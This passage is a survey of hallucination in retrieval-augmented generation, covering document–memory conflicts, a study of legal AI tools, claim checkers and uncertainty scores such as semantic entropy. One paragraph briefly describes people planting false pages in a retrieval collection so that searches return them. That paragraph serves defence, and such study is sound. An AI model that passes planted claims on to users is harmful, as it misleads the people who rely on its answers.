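*TaSR-RAG* (2026) examined another system's errors in cases where the search had found the evidence, and traced 64.5% of them to steps after retrieval and re-ranking. Because the analysis excluded failed searches, this figure doesn't show that most RAG errors come from the model. The most common errors in these later steps were failing to extract the exact answer from a passage (33%) and drawing the wrong conclusion from it (30%).

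*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) mapped how information flows through the model from input to answer, and compared correct answers with wrong ones. The model combined evidence through more steps, and in closer connection with the question, when it answered correctly. In wrong answers, the passage text dominated and took a shallower route through the model. Such maps could help flag errors, and the paper also tries to correct errors by changing the flow while the model answers.

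Using a stronger model is a simpler remedy. In the test by Das and colleagues, with BM25 as the retriever, replacing Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-5 cut the share of civil-law answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim from 45.8% to 8.3%. The problem remains on harder tasks, since recent models tested on HalluHard still made claims that went beyond sources they had cited correctly. Irrelevant text around the right passage can also lower accuracy, so *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) proposes splitting up the retrieved text.

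### Conflicts between documents and memory

A passage can contradict another passage or the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adds conflicts within memory, which can cause wording-dependent errors.

Researchers study conflicts between documents and memory by giving a model a passage that supports a different answer from the one it learned. Results vary widely, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a passage with another, and models kept to their memorized answer in 47% of cases. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages supporting the false answer, and models followed the document 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, though the experiments were also three years apart. The amount of text seems to matter too.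 In a 2022 experiment with 50 to 100 passages, models gave the memorized answer in less than 3.6% of cases.

A model answers wrongly when it follows a retrieved document that contradicts its correct memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that call for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible passage that contradicted this knowledge.

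Retrieved documents also have less influence on a model's answers about facts that change over time, which are the facts retrieval is supposed to update. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages influenced answers least on these facts and on facts open to dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted a passage's influence better than how well known the fact was.

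*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) points out that most remedies favor either the retrieved document or the model's memory. Some make the model follow the document more closely, which corrects outdated memories but also lets through false claims from the document. Others protect the model's memory, which keeps out false claims but leaves outdated memories uncorrected. A remedy that works in both cases has to determine which source is more reliable for each question.

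Adjusting the model's internals is not yet a dependable alternative. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, seem to push the model toward the document's answer and others toward the memorized one. But *Memory vs. Context?* cites work by Li and colleagues showing that heads can switch roles when the conflict between document and memory changes slightly.

### False, outdated and planted documents

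A sufficiency check won't detect a false document, because a passage can count as sufficient context even if it supports a wrong answer. Rashtchian and Juan's example of sufficient context is a passage that falsely places room 404 at CERN.

Official sources can also be wrong. Afane and colleagues scored STARA against a report that US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months compiling. The report listed ten states with programs or laws that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits. STARA found five more, including Vermont, and the researchers confirmed them. A system that faithfully summarized the report would have left Vermont out. Correcting for such omissions raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

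Other documents were once correct but are now outdated. Lexis+ AI described a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as valid while citing the decision that overturned it. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, but Magesh and colleagues suspect that its AI tool uses the flag only to hide citations after writing the text. If so, the outdated claim stays in the answer without the link that would help a lawyer catch it. It is safer to filter documents by date or validity before the model reads them.

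People can also plant false claims by publishing or editing pages in the collection. A retriever that ranks passages by similarity cannot detect that a claim is false, so a search can return the planted page. Developers can limit who adds documents and record where each one came from, but a smaller collection covers fewer questions. Comparing sources helps only if they are independent, because copies of the same false page will agree with each other.

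### A test of commercial legal research tools

Law is a hard test for retrieval because a relevant document may be outdated or apply only in another state. Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024. The questions covered general legal research, differences between courts or over time, false assumptions and simple facts about cases. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose which to include based on the results.

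They count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply. A true statement with a misleading citation therefore counts as hallucinated. They classify refusals and true statements without citations as incomplete. To check the labels, a fourth rater independently reviewed 48 answers and agreed with the original raters on 85.4% of them.

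| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was low partly because it gave few direct answers. Its direct answers and those of Westlaw's tool were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

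The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's, and sources that didn't legally apply contributed to 38% and 23%, respectively. The categories overlap, and the researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which excerpts the model received.

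Both vendors objected. Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests of the Westlaw tool and suggested that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely ask. LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its data showed a much lower hallucination rate. It also said its promise of "hallucination-free" results referred to linked citations, which users can open and review. Magesh and colleagues reply that a link to a real case is little help if the case doesn't support the claim.

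Another objection to the first version of the study was that it disputed a Thomson Reuters executive's claim about AI-Assisted Research after testing only Ask Practical Law AI (LawNext, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). The researchers said Thomson Reuters had denied them access to AI-Assisted Research, according to Artificial Lawyer's *The GenAI TR/Lexis Study* (2024). When they later tested it, it had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

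Thomson Reuters's 90% and the study's 42% may both be accurate for the questions each used. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. Their results still refute the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations.

The tools they tested are now old. LexisNexis released a second generation in April 2024, and both companies have since introduced newer products. In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a test with 200 legal research questions. Three specialized tools and ChatGPT scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, while lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

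Afane and colleagues tested newer tools from both companies on their unemployment insurance questions. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, but they made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the government report, but half of its yes answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. The 58% and 64% measure accuracy, not hallucination rates. The researchers corrected STARA's score for omissions in the government report, but not these two.

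LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's newer tool CoCounsel. The brief cited real legal authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, so checking that the cited cases exist would not have caught the errors.

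## Checking an answer against its sources

Catching the false quotations in the *Farris* brief would have required comparing each one with the text of the case it cited. Automatic checkers make this kind of comparison after a model has written an answer. They split the answer into individual claims, look for evidence about each one, and judge whether the evidence supports it. A checker can use the retrieved documents if the answer came from them, but it has to find sources first if the answer came from the model's memory.

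### One answer, three verdicts

Suppose a page about an invented museum reads, "The Harbour Museum opened in 1931. Admission is free only on the first Sunday of each month." A chatbot retrieves the page and writes, "The Harbour Museum opened in 1931 and is free every Sunday. It has a rooftop café." The chatbot's answer contains three claims.

| Claim | Evidence on the page | Verdict | Possible action |
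|---|---|---|---|
| The Harbour Museum opened in 1931 | "opened in 1931" | Supported | Keep it |
| The Harbour Museum is free every Sunday | "free only on the first Sunday of each month" | Contradicted | Correct it |
| The Harbour Museum has a rooftop café | None | Not in the source | Delete it or search further |

The café may well exist, so the third claim is a faithfulness error but not necessarily a factuality error.

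*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that uses a language model to split the answer into claims, one sentence at a time. Each claim has to make sense by itself, which is why "It" became "The Harbour Museum" in the table. The model must also keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because dropping one changes what needs checking. The checker doesn't give the model the source, which could influence how it words the claims.

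RT4CHART divides a long source into overlapping chunks of 25 sentences, and a judge model compares every claim in the answer with every chunk. A claim provisionally counts as contradicted if any chunk contradicts it; otherwise, it counts as supported if any chunk supports it. The judge then rereads the whole source, because the evidence for a claim may be scattered. One example is the claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the source limits extensions to free trials, another limits them to verified new users, and a third gives the length. A chunk that contains only some of these sentences can't confirm the claim. After the second reading, RT4CHART flags the whole answer if any claim has failed.

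A system can then repair the answer. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. CaLM keeps only the statements it can confirm. AGREE looks for more evidence about unsupported statements, and RARR writes sub-questions to guide that search. Deleting an unsupported claim is simpler than searching again, but it can remove a claim that is true.

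### Searching the web for evidence

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks answers that have no fixed source. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model first extracts self-contained claims from the answer. For each claim, it runs five Google searches, using the results of each to write the next query. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

The choice of search engine may matter little for well-documented topics. *FactAlign* (2024), which presents a way to train models to write more factual long answers, searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

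The text the checker reads matters more. SAFE reads only the snippets on the search results page, which may leave out the decisive passage. One claim in the HalluHard check concerned leptoquarks, hypothetical particles that could affect a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the cited paper was a general review of the subject. HalluHard's judge opened the paper, found the discussion and accepted the claim. Such missing context explained half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong.

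### Three kinds of judge

An entailment model is a small network that classifies pairs of texts by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These are the three verdicts in the museum example, and the model's small size lets it produce them quickly and with little compute.

A language model can also act as the judge, following instructions to compare the answer with the source and write a verdict. Developers can use it without further training and ask it for reasons, but it tends to flag passages that the source supports. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to mark unsupported passages in other models' answers, then audited 90 answers containing 220 marked passages. Most of the judge's errors were false alarms, especially in list-like answers, and clear misses were rare.

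Token-level detectors score each token, so they can show a reader which words to doubt. *LettuceDetect* (2025) does this with a small network that processes the source and answer together. Other detectors compare a language model's internal activity when it processes the answer with and without the source.

### RAGTruth and its missing labels

To compare these judges, researchers need answers with known errors. Many use *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 answers that six models gave to 2,965 tasks. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described restaurants and nightlife venues from structured data and reviews, and summarized news articles.

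Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated passages in each answer. They agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of marked passages, and answers on which they differed considerably got a third review. They sorted the errors into conflicts with the source and additions to it, and labeled each as evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, the source gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the answer gave 20 to 32. Additions were much more common than conflicts. They count as hallucinations even if they may be true, but an extra label lets researchers exclude such cases.

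The final labels still missed many errors. When the company Blue Guardrails had 408 of the answers annotated again, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues relabeled the 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set and found 1.68 times as many answers with hallucinations. In one overlooked error, the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew" when the source listed 100 sick people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew.

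The relabeling has limits too. Two of the researchers who built RT4CHART decided the labels for the 1,546 answers where a language model's judgment differed from the original label. They spot-checked only 70 of the others, so there are probably still some errors where the original label and the model's judgment were both wrong. Even trained annotators make mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, they were right only about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two agreed.

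Detectors look worse than they are when some hallucinations in the test data are unlabeled. In the original RAGTruth experiments, GPT-4-turbo flagged 97.9% of the answers with labeled hallucinations, but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged had such labels. Some of the others probably did contain hallucinations.

On the 408 answers with fuller labels, RT4CHART caught 71.8% of the answers with hallucinations, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged did contain them. Vectara's commercial detector, which scores each answer as a whole, raised no false alarms but caught only 26.9%. RT4CHART used GPT-4o mini to check the answers. The same model did nearly as well with a single prompt and without splitting the answer, catching 63.0% with 86.1% of its flags correct. Splitting helped much more with finding the exact words at fault. RT4CHART scored 0.40 on this task and the single prompt scored 0.08, measured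 by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct.

A stronger model made a larger difference to how many faulty answers the checker caught. When GLM-4.7 did both the splitting and the judging, RT4CHART caught 98.3% of the faulty answers, and 80.8% of its alarms were correct. But on the larger relabeled set, a third of its alarms were false.

### Judges compared on the same answers

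SIRIN, a free toolkit released in August 2026, runs different detectors on the same data. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) compared small classification networks, language-model judges and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. These probes used activity from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as it read the source, question and answer. The table gives each detector's AUROC on RAGTruth's original labels.

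| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as judge, trained for the task | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge, instructions only | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| Best of three probes | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained for the task | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 |
| ModernBERT, trained for the task | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, instructions only | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |

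Training made the most difference, moving Qwen3-4B from last place on questions to first, ahead of GPT-5.4-mini. But training can teach a judge the quirks of a dataset, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that such quirks may correlate with RAGTruth's labels. Part of the trained judge's lead may also come from learning which errors the annotators tended to overlook. Parchiev and colleagues caution that detectors may need recalibrating for a new subject.

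The trained judge also did best on answers that Qwen3-4B itself had written to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. It scored 0.870, compared with 0.846 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.784 for the best probe. A method that combined measures of the answering model's own uncertainty, and needed no labeled errors for training, scored 0.690.

The toolkit can also check whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question before the model responds. On this task, DeBERTa-v3, which had already been trained on entailment, and GPT-5.4-mini both scored 0.913, while ModernBERT did no better than guessing. Judging whether a passage can answer a question therefore seems similar to judging what the passage implies.

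Locating errors was harder. On PsiloQA, a dataset with marked errors, the best probe scored 0.760 and the trained judge 0.758. Without training, Qwen3-4B completely failed to mark the faulty text.

Parchiev and colleagues also used the verdicts to filter answers in a system that answers questions from stored records of past conversations. GPT-5.4-mini judged each answer against the retrieved records, and the system withheld the most suspect 20%. Per 100 questions, this cut wrong answers from about 38 to 25, but also cut right answers from 62 to 55.

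### Reading the answer with and without the documents

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that retrieved documents should affect a model's processing of a word more when the word is based on them. An open-weight model reads the finished answer twice, once with the question and documents and once with the question alone. This model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer, so the method can also check answers from models whose internal activity is hidden.

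For each token i of the answer, CORTEX takes the vector from the model's last layer in both readings and subtracts one from the other:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents).

This difference can mislead when the answer builds on itself. Suppose a document says that a train leaves at nine and takes two hours, and the answer repeats both facts before concluding that it arrives at eleven. "Eleven" follows from the earlier words of the answer, so adding the document may change its vector very little. CORTEX therefore calculates a second quantity,

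cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σ αᵢⱼ Δhⱼ,

where the sum runs over the earlier tokens j of the answer, and αᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j. The sum estimates how much of the documents' influence arrived through the earlier tokens, and cᵢ is what remains. A small classifier, trained on labeled tokens, turns both quantities into a suspicion score. A final step smooths the scores on the assumption that neighboring tokens usually share a label, so a lone high score counts for less.

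On RAGTruth's questions, CORTEX scored a token-level AUROC between 0.924 and 0.937, depending on which of three models was used. The best rival method scored between 0.888 and 0.908. CORTEX's average precision, which accounts for how rare hallucinated tokens are, was lower, at 0.55 to 0.59. With Qwen3-8B, the difference Δh alone gave an average precision of 0.473. Adding c raised it to 0.534, and then adding smoothing raised it to 0.594.

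CORTEX did less well at judging whole answers, each of which it gives the score of its highest-scoring token. Other detectors had a higher AUROC in four of six comparisons, none of which included a language-model judge. CORTEX's best whole-answer score on RAGTruth's questions was 0.908, compared with 0.935 for SIRIN's trained judge, though the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Checking names and numbers

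In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) check the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer instead of full claims. For each one, their method finds the most relevant part of the retrieved text and scores how well the wording, meaning and numbers match. Number matching makes up half of a number's score and a tenth of a name's. Signs of a contradiction lower the score.

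A name can match a document by accident, so the method also tests whether the match is stable. It recalculates the score after removing the best piece of evidence, and after stripping out punctuation, capitals, extra spaces or symbols. A match that disappears under these changes counts as weak. Removing evidence can penalize a true fact that appears only once in the documents, but the stability test was still the most useful part of the method. Leaving it out lowered the average AUROC by 5.5 points.

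A language model then trains on these scores, learning to copy an answer and put tags around unsupported names and numbers. Jia and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth and on two question sets from *RAGBench* (2024), a collection whose support labels come from GPT-4. Average AUROC for whole answers ranged from 0.796 to 0.876 across three models, compared with 0.770 to 0.842 for the strongest competing method. For single names and numbers on RAGTruth, it was lower, at 0.770 to 0.783.

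In one of their examples, the question is which of two mountains is taller. The documents give Khunyang Chhish as 7,823 meters and Masherbrum as 7,821, and the answer repeats both heights correctly but calls Masherbrum taller. The trained model rightly flags the answer, but it tags "7821 m" as unsupported even though the documents contain that height. A check of separate names and numbers can't precisely mark a mistake in the comparison between them.

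### When the checker is wrong

Splitting an answer into claims can lose a connection in the same way. If an answer says that a museum raised its prices because attendance had fallen, a splitter might produce one claim that prices rose and another that attendance fell. The source could support both claims without supporting the causal link between them.

Extracting claims can nevertheless work well. In the HalluHard check, the automatic extractor found 128 claims in ten answers and should have left out only one. It found every claim that the two human annotators had found, plus three valid ones that both had missed.

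Deciding how closely a claim must match its source was harder. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice to guide students with questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. HalluHard's judge rejected the claim because the book doesn't contain those questions, but the human annotators accepted it. HalluHard's judge made the opposite mistake on a claim about a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri", accepting a general rule about puns in trademarks that the court had not stated. A human reviewer agreed with the HalluHard judge's content verdicts on 86 of 100 legal claims. RT4CHART can make a similar mistake by accepting a firm claim that the source makes only tentatively.

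A checker can also apply its rules correctly and still approve a false claim. RT4CHART checks claims only against the retrieved text, so it would approve the room 404 myth if a retrieved page presented it as fact.

The same rule makes a checker reject true claims when the source is incomplete. Furumai and colleagues consider this acceptable, or even desirable, in customer support, where a company may want answers based only on approved documents. In a general assistant, the rule could remove useful information that the model had correctly recalled.

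## Estimating uncertainty from what the model writes

For some questions, nobody has a source to check the answer against. Even when a source exists, a developer may want a warning before paying for a search. Uncertainty scores use the model's own output instead of a source. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, at least two had to be wrong, so anyone who saw all three had reason to doubt each one.

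The choice of score depends partly on how much access a developer has to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors, distinguishes methods that need only the text of the answers, those that also need word probabilities, and those that need the model's internal activity. Four common signals can be computed without the internal activity.

| Signal | Input | Output | Extra cost |
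|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | One answer and the probability of each token | A score for the answer | Almost none |
| Agreement among answers | One answer and several repeats | A score for each sentence | Several more answers, each compared with the original |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers to one question | A score for the question | Ten more answers, compared with one another |
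| Stated confidence | The model's reply about its own answer | A percentage, or a probability of "True" | One short reply, or more if the model first sees other answers |

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

Repeated answers can differ because the model lacks the fact or because the question has more than one right answer. A model asked for the capital of Georgia might answer "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" the other half, even if it reliably recalls both. Statisticians call uncertainty from limited information epistemic and uncertainty inherent in the data aleatoric. An ambiguous question produces the aleatoric kind, since no amount of geographical knowledge would settle which Georgia the user meant.

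The difference affects what a system should do next. A search could find Kalai's birthday, but for Georgia it would be better to ask whether the user means the country or the US state. Most uncertainty scores are high in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not separate the two kinds, and suggest that separating them would be an advance. A developer can test for ambiguity by making the question more specific. Adding "the country" should make the answers about Georgia more consistent, but no clarification would help with a birthday the model never learned.

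### The probabilities of the words

A model computes a probability for each token as it writes, so an uncertainty score based on these probabilities doesn't require generating more answers. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12.

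Developers therefore often average the logarithms of the probabilities. Perplexity, a common score, is e raised to the negative of that average. A higher perplexity makes an answer more suspect, and both of these answers have a perplexity of 1.11. Farquhar and colleagues note that averaging to correct for length has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. Another score, token-level entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

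The main weakness of such scores is that they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability, so each can look doubtful even if the model always names the same city.

*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) adds that token-level entropy is often insufficient for reasoning tasks, where correctness depends on the response as a whole. If a model misreads a price in the first line of a calculation but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly, almost every later token is likely given the text before it. The average entropy can therefore be low even though the result is wrong.

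Some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two substitutes. A developer can sample many answers and count which tokens come next, or have an open-weight model compute the probabilities for the finished answer. The open-weight model is cheaper, but its probabilities reflect its own uncertainty about the text. It may assign a low probability to a correct but obscure name because it never learned the name.

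### Agreement among repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the model's text. It asks the model the same question several more times and checks whether the new answers support or contradict the original. Suppose a chatbot writes that a little-known chemist was born in Leeds and won a medal in 1962. If nine of ten new biographies also give Leeds as the birthplace, but eight give a different year for the medal, the year is more suspect than the birthplace. In a version called SelfCheck-Prompt, a language model makes the comparisons.

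Simpler comparisons look only at the words. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a set of detection methods, pools the sampled answers with the answer under test and estimates how common each token t is:

p(t) = (count(t) + 1) / (N + |V|),

where N is the number of tokens in the pool and |V| the number of different ones. In a pool of 300 tokens, of which 100 are different, a word that occurs 11 times gets 12/400, or 0.03. A word that occurs once gets 0.005. The method then adds the probabilities of words with very similar meanings, and an answer full of rare words gets a high suspicion score. This takes little computing power and is easy to inspect, but it can miss a small change that reverses the meaning, such as a "not".

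Comparing meanings still leaves some difficulties. If none of the new biographies mentions a medal, the model may have invented it, or the medal may be too minor to come up often. Alansari and Luqman also report that methods based on agreement struggle with subtle factual errors, and that the methods' results depend heavily on how developers vary the prompts and sample the answers.

### Semantic entropy

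Farquhar and colleagues calculate semantic entropy, the spread of repeated answers over different meanings, in three steps.

1. The model answers the same question ten times at temperature 1, a setting that produces varied answers.
2. Software groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other.
3. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy of the totals.

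The entailment test takes the question into account. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", although "Paris" by itself would not entail the full sentence. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Grouping ten answers takes at least nine comparisons, if they all mean the same thing, and at most 45, if they all differ. Each comparison can require two judgments, one in each direction. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for these judgments because it agreed well with human raters.

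If p(c) is the total probability of the answers with meaning c, rescaled so that the totals for all meanings add up to 1, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the meanings. Developers who can't see the probabilities can use the share of answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version performs about as well.

Suppose six of ten answers have one meaning, three have another and one has a third. The proportions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their terms in the sum are about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23. The semantic entropy is therefore about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The highest possible score for ten answers is about 2.30, when each has a different meaning. The score is calculated for the question as a whole, so it doesn't show which answer is right. If the six matching answers are correct, a user who receives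 one of them gets the same warning as a user who receives a wrong one.

If all ten answers are identical and wrong, there is only one meaning, with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten identical right answers. The score measures how much the answers vary, and a model that learned a misconception in training may repeat it every time. Taking 100 samples instead of ten would only give stronger evidence that the model is consistent. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this limit in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Detecting such mistakes requires other evidence, such as a source or, in some cases, the model's internal activity.

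Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms when the grouping is too strict. In one test, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both were right, but the year doesn't entail the exact date, so the software put the answers in different groups and flagged the question. On a question about which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants, the model phrased "the industrial sector" in several ways. The software correctly grouped these answers together, while a score based on the exact wording raised a false alarm.

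*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out two further limits. A small sample may leave out a plausible meaning. For example, an answer the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from ten samples about 60% of the time. Sorting answers into groups also discards degrees of similarity, so two slightly different dates count as no closer than two different centuries. Two later variants, Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, use graded similarity scores instead.

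The method also needs some variety in the samples. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the score is close to 0 for almost any question. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. But *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that increasing variety by drawing more samples or using more random settings adds computation and instability, and proposes training the model further instead.

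### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the answer. However, answers marked "90% sure" may not be correct 90% of the time.

Another way is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method for this, called P(True), in 2022. The model first produces several answers to a question. It then receives the list, followed by its most probable answer, and labels that answer "(a) True" or "(b) False". The score is the probability the model gives to "a", which carries more information than the label alone. Farquhar and colleagues improved the method's results by putting up to 20 solved examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues test a version that needs less computation, in which the model assesses a single answer.

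Stated confidence can be too low as well as too high. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Nie (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about US economic statistics, stock prices and central bank decisions between 1999 and 2026. After Nie controlled for easy guesses, the chance of being right by luck was about 27%. GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts, and it was right about 61% of those it said it did not know. If these figures cover the same facts, GPT-5 was right about nearly everything it claimed to know, so its claims to know a fact were much more informative than its claims not to.

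Nie also found errors in the other direction, in which models claimed knowledge up to seven quarters past the end of their measured knowledge. Telling models to answer as of a past date removed most of their claims to already know the outcome but left their accuracy unchanged. Instructions can therefore change what a model says about its knowledge without changing what it knows.

Training can improve these self-reports, but perhaps without making them reliable guides to accuracy in new subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. On questions similar to the training questions, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. In other subjects, it followed how consistently they chose the same answer. The ability to predict consistency appeared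 early in training and carried over to new datasets, while the ability to predict accuracy developed later and did not carry over.

A model trained this way may provide some of the benefit of repeated sampling while generating only one short reply. But on subjects it wasn't trained on, it could also have the same weakness as repeated sampling and report high confidence in a wrong answer that it would give every time.

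### The 2024 test of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues compared these signals on 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, questions typed into Google, and elementary mathematics. They had models answer in one sentence. They withheld the passages that come with some of the questions, because models made too few errors when given them. The six models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

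| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average of 0.790 means that it gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one in about four of five pairs. The average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for each family and size of model. The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method can't detect, so Farquhar and colleagues consider 0.790 a lower bound on how well it finds arbitrary errors. They also argue that arbitrary errors must have been a large share of the total, because semantic entropy finds only these and still beat a classifier that could in principle find others.

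P(True) seemed to improve as the models got larger, which suggests its disadvantage might shrink with more capable models. All six models date from 2023, so the size of the gap in 2024 is weak evidence about the systems people use now. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened.

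### Newer models and reasoning

OpenHalDet covers newer open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Li and colleagues ran the 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which include ordinary questions, summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. They gave every detector the same prompts and answers because earlier studies had used different settings, which made their results hard to compare. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer as correct, hallucinated or declined, and they excluded the declined ones from scoring.

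No kind of detector was best throughout, because results depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers. Results for stated confidence varied especially widely. Access to a model's internal activity raised the best achievable score but did not reliably improve results. Li and colleagues also found that collecting the evidence, for instance by generating more answers, often takes most of the computation. A slightly higher AUROC may therefore not justify a method that needs ten answers instead of one.

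Repeated sampling takes more compute with reasoning models, because each sample includes a chain of reasoning even if the final answer is only a few words long. Some newer methods instead use the token probabilities within a single response. EAS accumulates entropy along the reasoning, and HALT learns to recognize suspicious patterns in how the probabilities change from token to token. Both can use information from the middle of the response, which semantic entropy doesn't use if it compares only the final answers.

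*From Tokens to Semantics* combines scores based on words with scores based on meanings, because the two miss different errors. If a model gives a particular answer with a probability of 0.8, there is still an 11% chance that all ten samples will agree, in which case semantic entropy is 0. The word probabilities can still show that the model had alternatives. In one of the proposed methods, the number of meanings among the samples determines how the two kinds of score are used, and another method trains a classifier on both. Using both takes little extra computation, because the software has already generated the ten answers. But errors that a model makes consistently and with high probability remain hard to find even with the combination.

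### Long answers

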